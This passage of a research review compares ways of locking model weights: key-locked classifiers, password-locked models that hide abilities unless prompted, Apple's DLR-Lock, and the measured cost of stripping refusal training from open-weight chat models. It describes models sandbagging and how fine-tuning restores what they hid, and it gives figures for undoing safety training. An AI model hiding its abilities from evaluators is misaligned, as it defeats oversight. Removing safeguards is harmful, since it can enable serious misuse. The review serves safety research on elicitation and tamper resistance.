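A perfect block, as they define it, reduces g(n) to zero. In Yan's table, the attacker's network with 50 samples did better than one trained from scratch on 5,000, so the locked file reduced the need for labelled data by a factor of more than 100.

Deep-Lock looks very different by this measure. Ten per cent of MNIST is 6,000 pictures, and Yan's network reached 96.9% when trained from scratch on 5,000. The two networks are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but an attacker with that much data would clearly have done better to delete the encrypted weights and start again. Deep-Lock therefore did about as well as a lock can against this attack, although the network it protected could be replaced with a few thousand labelled digits and a short training run.

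The early papers omit the baseline, so most of their figures are ambiguous. When an attacker with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images reaches 86% accuracy, the lock may have failed, or the images may have been enough to learn the task from scratch. Likewise, 46% from 1,000 images could mean a strong lock or just too little data. AprilPyone and Kiya note in the feature-map paper that a practical attack has to cost less than training a new model, but they did not train one for comparison. An exception is the 87.43% that an attacker reached with 100 images against their weakest version. Training from scratch on 100 samples gives only 72.3% even on MNIST, so most of that accuracy must have come from the locked weights.

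The gap in Yan's table narrows because data and weights are largely substitutes. A network trained on five handwritten sevens will miss many of the ways people write a seven. After 500 it will have seen most of them, so starting from the locked weights adds little. The fine-tuned network starts close to 99% accuracy and has almost no room to improve. Someone with the owner's entire training set could reproduce the owner's model, and the locked file would then save only computing. The remaining gap is larger than the accuracy percentages suggest, because with 5,000 samples the network trained from scratch still made more than three times as many errors as the fine-tuned one, 3.1% against 0.9%.

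Suppose an owner sells hospitals a locked classifier of medical scans. A large hospital with thousands of diagnosed scans has more than enough data to remove a lock like Yan's. But it can also train its own classifier without breaking any licence, so it gains little from removing the lock. In the earlier inequality, the hospital's data raise B, the value of its best lawful option. They also limit the fee, since the hospital will pay no more than the owner's extra accuracy and the saved training are worth to it. A clinic with hardly any labelled scans would gain far more from an unlocked model. If unlocking took as few examples for scans as for digits, the clinic would need only about 50, which a specialist might label in a few hours. The need for data would then deter neither customer, though it could still matter for a rare disease, where even 50 labelled cases may be hard to find.

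### From digits to language models

A customer with 5,000 labelled examples can train a digit classifier from scratch, but not a general language model, so for language models g(n) stays large for any dataset an ordinary customer is likely to have. Fine-tuning another open-weight model on the same data is the more useful comparison.

That comparison can be unfavourable to an owner who has built on a public model. Yan also locked a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 after training it to tell positive from negative sentences in a public dataset. It scored 94.5% with a valid key and rejected every input with an invalid one. A customer who has the same sentences can train the same free Qwen model on them without having to remove the lock.

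Yan did not test removal on the language models, and other recent work on keys for such models has a similar gap. Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, scrambles the numbers just before a model's output layer unless the user has the key. On a Llama model with three billion parameters, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 31 with the key and 1.25 million without it. But Khan's test sets held only 20 examples each, and the scrambling slowed the model by about 40%. The design also assumes that nobody can bypass the scrambling code, but a user who downloads the model controls that code, as with the signature check in front of an OML model.

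Other designs are meant for models that the owner hosts. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, use a key to choose between two small add-ons to a model, one that reveals private data and one that hides it. They tested models of up to eight billion parameters against an adversary who can send queries but cannot access the weights. Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Lock*, train a model to refuse unless the prompt opens with a secret greeting, to protect against stolen account credentials. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *Locket*, want chatbot companies to sell features such as mathematics or coding separately, and report that attacks on their lock succeed less than 5% of the time. These designs may control server access well, but a low success rate among users of a hosted chatbot is weak evidence about how the locks would hold up against someone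 who can retrain the model.

The best figures for removal come from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), in which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues set out to learn whether safety testers could uncover abilities that a model hides. They trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they fine-tuned the locked models without using the password.

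For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full written answer carries more information than a letter choice, which for four options is at most two bits. If so, the digit experiments may overstate the number of examples needed to unlock a language model, since a digit's label is also a choice from a short list. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also restored full performance in locked models with 70 billion parameters from one correct demonstration, though they warn that password locks may be easier to undo than other kinds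 of hidden ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model's coding and mathematics abilities and found that fine-tuning on examples of either restored the other, even when the two had different passwords. If a company sold features under separate keys, a customer with examples of one feature could therefore unlock them all.

Removing the lock was harder without good examples. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance improved but often stayed well below what the locked model achieved with the password. An attacker who could only check whether answers were right could still recover most of the coding ability through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This required computation instead of example data, with one method generating 32,000 solutions over 50 rounds. Reinforcement learning did much worse on mathematics because the locked model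 rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

An owner could also build the lock in from the start of training instead of adding it to a finished model. In a toy experiment with very small networks, Greenblatt and colleagues found that this raised the very small amount of data needed for removal by a factor of two to four. They did not design their locks to resist fine-tuning, and they note that a developer determined to hide an ability might do so.

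## DLR-Lock: an architecture that makes every fine-tuning run more expensive

Greenblatt and colleagues could undo a password lock with a few good examples because their locked models still responded normally to training. To protect an open-weight model, an owner would have to make the training itself harder. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple published an attempt to do this in May 2026, *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*. Their method, DLR-Lock, rebuilds part of a language model so that it gives nearly the same answers but costs more to fine-tune, whatever someone wants to teach it. It has no key and hides no ability, so anyone can run the locked model.

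### The locking factor

Write f for the original model, g for the locked one, and C(f → p) for the least it costs to bring f to performance p on some task. Sakamoto and colleagues say that a method locks the model with locking factor κ (the Greek letter kappa), which must be above 1, and tolerance ε if it meets two conditions:

- **Quality.** On every task, the error of g is less than the error of f plus ε.
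- **Cost.** For every task and every level p, C(g → p) > κ × C(f → p).

The cost can be measured in GPU-hours (the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run), elapsed time or arithmetic operations. If a job takes 10 GPU-hours on the original model and κ is 6, it must take more than 60 on the locked one.

C is the cost of the cheapest strategy available to an attacker who has all the published weights and knows exactly how the owner locked them. The assumption that the attacker knows the method follows a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. This definition also means that an experiment can only put an upper bound on κ, as with any removal cost.

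The definition includes a comparison with an unlocked model, which most tests of key-locked classifiers lacked. But κ is a ratio, so a large κ can still mean a small expense if fine-tuning the unlocked model is cheap.

### Locks that algebra can undo

Many different sets of weights make a network compute exactly the same thing, and the simplest locks exploit this. Suppose two successive steps multiply a number by 2 and then by 3. The owner could change these weights to 0.002 and 3,000, and the result would still be six times the input. But training adjusts weights by small amounts, and the result is now much more sensitive to changes in the first weight. Adding 0.001 to that weight would originally have moved the product from 6 to 6.003, but now moves it to 9. Anyone fine-tuning the model has to take very small steps to keep it stable, so progress is slow.

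But anyone who inspects the weights can see the imbalance and even it out. An owner can also insert a matrix and its inverse between two layers with nothing else between them. An attacker can undo this by multiplying the layers together and splitting the product in a standard way, which gives the same result whatever the owner inserted. Sakamoto and colleagues treat the effort of either repair as negligible.

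They credit the term "model locking" to a 2025 workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, which aimed to make training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task. In a later paper by much the same team, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues multiply the largest singular values (the factors by which a layer stretches its inputs in different directions) of a few layers and add further layers that cancel the effect on the output. They tested this on a version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from which earlier researchers had removed biological knowledge. With a multiplier of 10,000, attempts to retrain that knowledge wrecked the model at all five learning rates (training step sizes) they tried.

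The same paper proves that an informed attacker can undo this whole class of lock. The attacker splits each stretched layer into k layers that share the stretching, which reduces a largest singular value of M to M^(1/k). One stretch of a million becomes two of a thousand, or six of ten. For a network with n layers, this takes at most (k − 1) × n extra layers, so the attacker's work rises in proportion to k. An owner who squares the multiplier, from a million to a trillion, only doubles the number of layers the attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues conclude that future locks will have to do something other than slow down convergence, the process by which training approaches its goal.

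### Locks found by training

An owner could instead embed the obstacle through training, so that no formula reverses it. Sakamoto and colleagues consider two versions. One is a barrier-based lock, which inserts a component that lets the model's calculations through but garbles the correction signals that training sends back. The owner has to train this component, since an attacker could recognise and remove a hand-made one. But a component trained to imitate part of a network tends to be smooth, so it passes the signals on. A barrier strong enough to garble them also makes it harder to preserve the model's quality.

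To make a penalty-based lock, the owner searches directly for weights that give the same outputs but resist fine-tuning. The search uses gradient descent, the usual training method, to find weights from which gradient descent works badly. The team tried a simplified version on a small two-layer network for handwritten digits, with 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. No run found weights that were both faithful to the original and much harder to train, although such weights exist, because the rescaling trick above produces them. This is slight evidence about large language models, though the difficulty seems general.

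A third approach, proposed by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, is to choose a secret mask early in pretraining that determines which weights the finished model uses. An attacker who doesn't know the mask adjusts all the weights and so trains a different network from the one the owner built. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this on a model of about 1.1 billion parameters. Sakamoto and colleagues object that an attacker may be able to detect the mask from statistics of the weights. They also point out that the masked and unmasked models both scored close to chance on questions with two possible answers, so the comparison cannot show that the mask preserves quality.

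### Cheap to run, expensive to train

DLR-Lock relies on a difference between running a network and training it. A typical language model is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention part combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, then processes each token separately. DLR-Lock replaces every MLP and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

1. **Running the model.** A layer takes a list of numbers X, multiplies it by its weights W and passes on the result, Y = WX. The computer can then discard X.
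2. **Training the model.** The computer starts from the error in the final answer and works backwards to find how each weight should change. As *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) sets out, the correction for W is the error signal arriving at Y multiplied by X. The computer must therefore have kept X, for every layer.
3. **The replacement.** The owner swaps each MLP for a long chain of thin layers. Each layer squeezes the d numbers that describe a token down to r numbers, applies a simple curve to them, expands them to d again and adds the result to its input.
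4. **The effect.** A thin layer has only about 2 × d × r weights, so many of them fit into the space of one MLP. But each receives a full list of d numbers, and training has to store about three such lists per token and layer.

In symbols, layer i of the chain computes

h(i+1) = h(i) + α(i) × U(i) σ(V(i) norm(h(i)))

where V(i) does the squeezing, U(i) the expanding, σ is the curve, α(i) is a trained scaling number and "norm" brings the list to a standard size. For Qwen3-0.6B, an open model from Alibaba with about 600 million parameters, r is 32 and each chain has 141 layers. With 28 blocks, that makes 3,948 thin layers.

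The number of stored values grows roughly in proportion to d/r, which is 1,024/32 = 32 for this model. A graphics processor can then fit far fewer tokens in memory at once, which wastes much of its processing capacity. Sakamoto and colleagues prove that κ is at least of the order of d/r for an attacker who keeps every intermediate result, provided the MLPs account for most of the memory and the locked model needs no fewer tokens than the original.

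Few attackers would store every intermediate result, because a standard technique called gradient checkpointing stores only some and recalculates the others when training needs them. Recalculating everything once raises the arithmetic from about 6 to 8 operations per weight and token. In the team's tests, the locked Qwen3-0.6B ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor without checkpointing. With checkpointing, training peaked at 31.8 gigabytes, less than the 37.6 that the unlocked model used. An attacker can therefore overcome the memory barrier on its own with about a third more arithmetic.

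The rest of the protection comes from slower computation and slower learning. Each thin layer can run only after the one before it has finished, and graphics processors run long chains of small multiplications inefficiently. The locked model also learns more slowly from the same text, which the team attributes to a mismatch between the new chains and training recipes developed for ordinary MLPs.

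The owner builds the chains by distillation, first training each one separately to reproduce its MLP's outputs, over 500,000 steps. Small errors add up across the 28 blocks, so the owner then trains the chains together for 100,000 steps to match the original model's predictions. This training only copies a function, so it avoids the problem with the penalty-based lock, which searches for weights that resist training. The published file omits the original MLP weights, and no known algebraic shortcut recovers them.

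### What the owner gives up in quality and speed

The first condition in the definition of locking is that the locked model stays about as good as the original. The table shows percentage accuracy on seven standard tests for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models that Sakamoto and colleagues locked.

| Test | 0.6B original | 0.6B locked | 8B original | 8B locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 40.3 | 36.8 | 73.0 | 58.1 |
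| ARC Easy (school science) | 55.9 | 50.7 | 80.9 | 76.9 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 33.7 | 29.0 | 56.7 | 49.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 47.3 | 43.5 | 74.9 | 70.1 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 56.4 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 68.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 63.8 | 63.8 | 86.6 | 83.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 67.3 | 65.3 | 77.8 | 75.7 |

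The small model lost up to about five points. The 8B model lost 15 points on MMLU, which left it barely ahead of the unlocked Qwen3 1.7B model, which scored 55.4. This makes the locked 8B model a poor product for somebody who needs factual knowledge.

Sakamoto and colleagues give two explanations. They used the same amount of text in the second phase for every model size, which was too little for the bigger models, and they did not have Alibaba's training data. Tripling the second phase for the 0.6B model lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 23.5 to 21.5, the same as the original's. When they locked models that they had trained themselves on the same text, accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points. But those models' MMLU scores were near guessing both before and after locking, so a loss of knowledge would not have shown up in them. An owner with its own data and a bigger budget may well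 do better, but the paper includes no strong 8B model that kept its performance after locking.

Locked models are also slower to run, although they do about the same total amount of arithmetic. With specially written code, the locked 8B model took 3.46 times as long as the original to process a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, and 1.21 times as long for 32,768 tokens, where attention accounts for most of the computation. These figures don't include generating the answer, which happens one token at a time and leaves little work to do in parallel, so a person chatting with the model could notice a larger slowdown than the 1.21 times measured for the long prompt.

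### Between 6.4 and 109 times the cost

To test resistance, the team fine-tuned the original and locked versions of Qwen3-0.6B on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used four learning rates and three random seeds, with about 41 million tokens per run. At the highest rate, the locked model broke down. At the other three, it improved more slowly than the original and finished with worse results. Its best result corresponds to a perplexity of about 12.2, against 10.3 for the original.

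The locked model never reached the original's best level, so for that target direct fine-tuning fails at any cost within the experiment. For a fair ratio, Sakamoto and colleagues take the best level that the locked model did reach and ask how quickly the original got there. The original needed 4.8 times fewer tokens. Only the locked model had to recalculate its intermediate results, which adds the factor of 4/3, so the arithmetic came to at least

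4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4 times as much.

In elapsed time, the ratio was 109. The true ratio for this attack should lie between the two. The lower one would be accurate only if every arithmetic operation ran equally fast, but a processor takes much longer to run 141 small layers than one large MLP. The higher one comes from unoptimised software that sends each small operation to the processor separately. This slows the locked model far more than the original, and an attacker can avoid much of the slowdown.

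The paper's timings allow a rough estimate in between. Without optimisation, one training step took 24.1 times as long on the locked model as on the original. An off-the-shelf compiler, which bundles the small operations together, cut the ratio to 5.26. Multiplying this by the 4.8 for extra tokens gives about 25. Someone who wrote fast code for training the chains, as the team did for running them, might lower this figure.

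LoRA, which usually takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it freezes the model and trains small add-ons, did not get round the lock. The team attached the add-ons to the attention parts, which DLR-Lock leaves unchanged, but the correction signals still had to travel back through all the frozen chains. The resulting perplexity was about 14, worse than with full fine-tuning. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not close the gap either. The experiments do not include the kind of weight rescaling that Rosati and colleagues used against their own lock. If part of the 4.8 comes from badly scaled weights in the chains, rescaling might recover it with little compute.

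When the team limited the fine-tuner to one million tokens of text, the attacker needed more computing but not more data, which bears on the original claim that an attacker would need a large dataset. Both models read the text repeatedly and reached their best results after similar amounts of training, but the locked model took about 25 times as long in unoptimised software and ended up slightly worse.

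### The most that any lock can cost an attacker

No lock can cost more to remove than training an equivalent model from scratch, so the definition of locking assumes an attacker with a far smaller budget. Sakamoto and colleagues put the cost of distilling a new, unlocked model from the locked model's outputs at the same order of magnitude as pretraining.

This ceiling limits κ as well. If an equivalent unlocked model costs C_new, an attacker can always build it first and fine-tune it in the ordinary way, so

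κ ≤ 1 + C_new / C(f → p)

This limit falls as the fine-tuning job gets bigger. If a new model costs 250 times as much as the job, κ could be as high as 251. For a job 50 times larger, it could be no higher than 6. No lock can therefore meet the definition, which requires multiplying the cost of every job by the same large number.

An attacker may not need a whole new model, since only the MLPs have changed. They can copy everything else from the locked file and train ordinary MLPs to imitate the chains, using the owner's two phases in reverse. This takes about as much compute as locking because both involve training 28 components of similar size to reproduce the outputs of 28 others, then correcting the accumulated errors. In the team's grid, recovery to the best quality range took at least 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 6.3 × 10¹⁸ for locking. Each step of the second phase took less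 compute for the attacker, since ordinary MLPs do not require recalculation, but the attacker needed three times as many steps.

With DLR-Lock, the owner spends about as much to protect the model as an attacker spends to recover it, so the owner cannot make recovery very expensive without first spending nearly as much. A good cipher, by contrast, takes very little computation to use and an infeasible amount to break. An attacker also needs to recover the model only once, and can then reuse the copy or pass it on.

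The figure of 7.5 × 10¹⁸ for recovery leaves out the computing needed to run the locked model and collect its outputs, which would add roughly 40%, going by the paper's step counts. Quality was still improving when the experiments stopped, so a full recovery would take more computing. An attacker without the text that the owner used for locking would also get worse results. With about four times the computing, the recovered model reached a perplexity of 15.2 using the same text and 15.7 to 16.1 using substitutes from the web. However, Sakamoto and colleagues tested only one recovery method, so the figure they call a lower bound applies only to that method. Other methods they did not test, such as recovering only some of the chains, might take less computing.

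The next table gives the paper's figures for Qwen3-0.6B as multiples of the computing needed for one ordinary fine-tuning run on the unlocked model. The last row uses the paper's comparison with the "Chinchilla" rule, which gives the most efficient amount of training text for a model of a given size.

| Attacker's computing budget | Sensible strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about 6 | Stop fine-tuning early, or use another model | A weaker adaptation, or none |
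| About 6 to 50 | Fine-tune the locked model directly | One adapted model, somewhat worse than an unlocked one |
| More than about 50, with many adaptations planned | Replace the chains with ordinary MLPs once, then fine-tune normally | A reusable model of nearly the original quality |
| About 250 or more | Train or distil a new model | A model with no lock |

Someone with a single task has no reason to spend 50 on recovery when direct fine-tuning costs about 6. With several tasks, recovery becomes cheaper at the tenth, when it costs 50 + 10 = 60 in total and direct fine-tuning costs 10 × 6.4 = 64. If the slow chains bring the real multiple closer to 25, recovery becomes cheaper by about the third task. The last row probably understates the cost of replacing a good small model, because developers often train small models on far more text than they would under the rule.

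### Weaker results on other tasks

The factor of 4.8 was measured on one model and one collection of text. On the 1.7B version of Qwen3 it rose to 10.0, which would make the lock stronger at the larger size. The results were less favourable on models the team had trained itself. The table shows how many times more tokens the locked model needed to reach its best level (for SST-2, to reach 90% accuracy).

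| Fine-tuning task | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Alpaca (following instructions) | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| BeaverTails (answers that annotators judged unsafe) | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| OpenMathReasoning (worked mathematics) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| StarCoderData (computer code) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative sentences) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

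With the factor of 4/3 included, fine-tuning the locked 8B model took about 1.3 to 3.1 times as much arithmetic as fine-tuning the unlocked one, well short of 6.4. It took 15 to 40 times as long in unoptimised software. On SST-2, the locked 8B model needed slightly fewer steps than the unlocked one. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already separates positive from negative sentences, so fine-tuning barely has to change the MLPs. A lot of commercial fine-tuning may be similarly easy, because the model already has the knowledge and only has to learn what form of answer the customer wants.

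Another of their experiments shows that the depth of the chains does not explain the slower learning. They locked the 1.7B model with chains of seven different lengths, from 142 layers down to two, and also with a single wide layer. On WikiText-103, all eight versions needed similar amounts of text and stopped at similar levels. Greater depth only increased the time and memory needed for each step. An owner can therefore choose short chains to keep the model fast for its users, but then gives up most of the extra time that a deep chain adds to an attacker's fine-tuning.

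The largest model in the fine-tuning tests has eight billion parameters and was trained on only 140 billion tokens. It is unknown how much the lock would slow learning in a much larger model, or whether it would cause the loss of knowledge seen in the locked Qwen3-8B.

### Honest fine-tuners pay, and ordinary users can still break the licence

DLR-Lock raises the cost of fine-tuning a model whether the goal is to write malware or to use a hospital's own medical abbreviations. Sakamoto and colleagues accept this drawback because the lock doesn't depend on predicting which tasks are harmful. An owner could give approved customers the original weights, but those copies would be unlocked, and if one leaked, anyone could fine-tune the model without the added cost. Researchers who study open models by fine-tuning them would also have to pay the higher cost or ask the owner for the original weights.

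This makes the method reasonably well suited to a licence that forbids adaptation, but of little use for enforcing other terms. A hosting company that owes the developer a fee can serve the locked model without paying, because serving it requires no fine-tuning. A user can still do something the licence prohibits if the published model will already do it. The lock also does not stop a competitor from training a different model on the locked model's outputs, though it makes those outputs somewhat slower to produce.

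## Safety training in open-weight models: the price of removal and attempts to raise it

DLR-Lock is a research prototype, but many downloadable chat models already contain a technical restriction, because their developers have trained them to decline certain requests. Since 2023, researchers have been removing this training and publishing what it cost them. The work on key-locked networks mostly lacks such figures.

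### How refusal training works

A newly pretrained language model will continue almost any text, including a request for something harmful. To make it decline, a developer can fine-tune it on harmful questions paired with refusals, as *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes. Another common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it on those ratings. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a third method, adversarial training, in which developers invent attacks that draw harmful answers out of the model and then train it to resist them.

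Refusal training can enforce only one of the three kinds of licence term, the list of forbidden uses. It cannot collect a fee or prevent adaptation. No password turns the refusals off, so the model declines the same requests from everyone. Like the password locks that Greenblatt and colleagues removed with a few examples, refusal training leaves the model with the knowledge it needs to answer and changes only whether the model gives the answer.

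Researchers have tested safety training more than any other restriction on open weights, partly because anyone can download a popular model, fine-tune it and count how often it still refuses. The restriction also matters in practice because a model that no longer refuses may help people do serious harm. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) say in *TamperBench* that researchers have proposed dozens of defences in the past several years.

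### Under $200, and under 20 cents

Meta invested heavily in safety training before it released Llama 2-Chat in 2023. That October, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had undone this training with a single graphics processor and a budget of less than $200. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, then refused only about 1% of harmful instructions on two tests and kept its general abilities on two others.

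*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported a much lower price the same month, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI kept on its own servers but let customers fine-tune for a fee. Fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, made the model responsive to nearly any harmful instruction.

The two figures concern different models and different kinds of access, so they do not show that the price fell a thousandfold. The OpenAI customer never received any weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a company can detect such an attack on its own service and revoke the result, whereas nobody can recall an altered copy of an open-weight model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues from the same experiment that restricting open weights is misdirected, because the weakness affects every model that customers can fine-tune.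 The paper is right about where the weakness lies, but it understates the difference between a permanent copy and an account that OpenAI can close.

Both prices cover only computing, not the researchers' time and skill, which would have cost far more than $200 at commercial rates. But most users do not need that skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Anyone who finds a suitable copy pays nothing beyond the download.

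Safeguards have not become much harder to remove since 2023. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that safeguards can be removed in minutes with a few dozen examples. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues describe technical protections for open-weight models as "immature". They also say that fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which tries to remove harmful knowledge from a finished model.

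The same update says that some evidence suggests circumvention is getting cheaper relative to defence. Its main example is an experiment in which 250 malicious documents inserted into a model's training data made the model misbehave in response to particular prompts. The experiment involved sabotage during training, so it is weak evidence about the cost of removing refusals from a finished model.

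The full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February and concludes that current techniques for managing AI risks are "improving but insufficient". According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the report considers tamper-resistant training promising but so far hard to achieve robustly. Tamper resistance is how much hostile fine-tuning a model's safeguards withstand before they fail. The framework describes the goal as making removing the safeguards comparable to full retraining, which is also the strongest wording of the OML claim.

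### The cost of making an assistant without refusals

The $200 price is easier to judge against the cost of the alternatives. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of its own attacks on safety training with that of building an assistant from a pretrained model through instruction tuning. A pretrained model only continues text, and instruction tuning teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. A developer who used instruction tuning without safety training would have no refusals to remove.

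The dollar column below assumes a price of $3 per GPU-hour, which is an illustration and not a figure from the paper.

| Work done | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals, five earlier studies | 0.38 to 1.08 | $1 to $3 |
| Removing refusals, Feng and colleagues, models of 3 to 8 billion parameters | 1.00 to 1.83 | $3 to $5 |
| Instruction tuning, Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters) | 500 | $1,500 |
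| Instruction tuning, InfinityInstruct (7 billion) | 1,024 | $3,072 |
| Instruction tuning, Orca (13 billion) | 2,560 | $7,680 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning takes about 270 to 1,400 times as many GPU-hours as their attacks. Both figures are relative to their most compute-intensive attack, which took 1.83 GPU-hours. The upper figure also compares a 13-billion-parameter model trained on older A100 processors with an 8-billion-parameter model on newer H200s. The lower figure is fairer because it compares two models of about the same size.

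The ratio explains why somebody who wants an unrestricted assistant would strip the refusals from a finished one rather than train one. The absolute figures matter more for deterrence, because they limit how much refusal training can cost an attacker. Henderson and colleagues' measure reveals a similar limit, but a far higher one. When a developer publishes the pretrained version of a model alongside the assistant, an attacker can start from that instead. In this example, if removing the refusals cost more than a few thousand dollars, an attacker with the necessary training data could do the instruction tuning themselves. A defence that made removal a thousand times more expensive would therefore deter such an attacker no more than one that made it roughly 270 times more expensive.

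This ceiling is approximate. Instruction tuning also needed between 940,000 and five million training examples in the three cases above. The resulting assistant may be worse than the original developer's, and the cost would be higher for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Feng and colleagues do not test against this kind of attacker. They assume one who can afford to fine-tune the model but not to repeat the later stages of its training.

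The comparison also omits the loss in quality, which can be large. One seven-billion-parameter model scored 89.4% on a test of school mathematics before Feng and colleagues removed its refusals, and between 35.0% and 87.8% afterwards, depending on the method they used. An attacker who chose the method well would therefore lose very little capability.

### Training against a simulated attacker

If removal is cheap because a short training run undoes the refusals, a developer can try to make that run fail. Henderson and colleagues proposed this in their work on self-destructing models. Their experiment, which tried to stop a small language model from learning to infer a person's gender from a biography, used a method called meta-learned adversarial censoring. Each round of training has three stages:

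1. The developer copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on the blocked task for K steps, as an adversary would. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.)
2. The developer measures how well the copy does on the blocked task after each step.
3. The developer adjusts the original model so that such copies would do worse, while the original stays good at a permitted task, in this case inferring the person's profession.

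Write θ for the weights of the original model and θₖ for those of the copy after k steps. If L stands for the average error on a task, the training looks for weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

L(permitted task, θ) − (1/K) × [L(blocked task, θ₁) + … + L(blocked task, θ_K)]

The minus sign rewards errors on the blocked task, which creates a loophole when there are only two possible answers. A model that is wrong every time has learned the task perfectly, and an adversary can get the right answers by reversing the model's. Henderson and colleagues closed the loophole by letting the simulated adversary readjust the model's final scores before they measured the error.

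At every amount of data tried in the experiment, an adversary who fine-tuned the blocked model did about as well as one who started from random weights, so the published file saved the adversary almost no data. The method had no apparent effect without simulated attacks, but with 16 simulated steps the block held against up to 1,000 steps of real fine-tuning.

That is encouraging, because the protection extended far beyond the attack the developers had rehearsed. But the model was a tiny version of BERT, an early language model, with only one narrow task to block and one to preserve. The researchers needed examples of the blocked task in advance, and they measured only how much data an attacker would need, leaving computing requirements to later work. They also acknowledged that an adversary might escape the block by resetting parts of the network, though this would lose some of the benefit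 of pretraining. A general assistant is probably harder to protect, because much of what it needs for a harmful answer is also useful for harmless ones.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, applies the same idea to large language models. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues published it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, give a general formula for defences of this type:

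training objective = L_align(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

L_align is the ordinary objective, which keeps the released model useful and inclined to refuse. θ′ is the model after a simulated attack, and R penalises whatever the developer does not want in θ′, such as progress towards harmful answers. The number λ sets the weight of that penalty, so a larger value puts more emphasis on resisting the simulated attack and less on everything else the model has to do.

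### What outside testers found

Defences usually perform much better in their designers' tests than in later attacks by other teams. Casper and colleagues found that papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other teams tested them, the best defences withstood only several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure, but takes it from a 2025 paper, so it is not a second measurement.

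For TAR, the difference arose partly because the original tests were narrow. According to Zloczower and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated TAR and another defence, RepNoise. The changes that overturned the original conclusions included some as minor as a different random seed. An attacker can make such changes for the cost of another run, so a defence that survives only one version of an attack hardly raises the cost of removal.

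Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make such tests comparable. They tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which included a published defence, and tried 40 variants of each attack on each model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions.

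Every model failed, with worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, so a customer can weaken the restriction unintentionally.

The condition on exam scores makes these results more useful than a count of refusals. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful was one whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. A model that degraded may agree to any request, but it is unlikely to give much useful help.

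TAR did better than most defences on harmfulness, lowering the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the defended model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 without the defence. Eight percentage points of that loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Honest users would have to accept a much weaker model, while attackers could still get harmful answers from it or switch to a better model.

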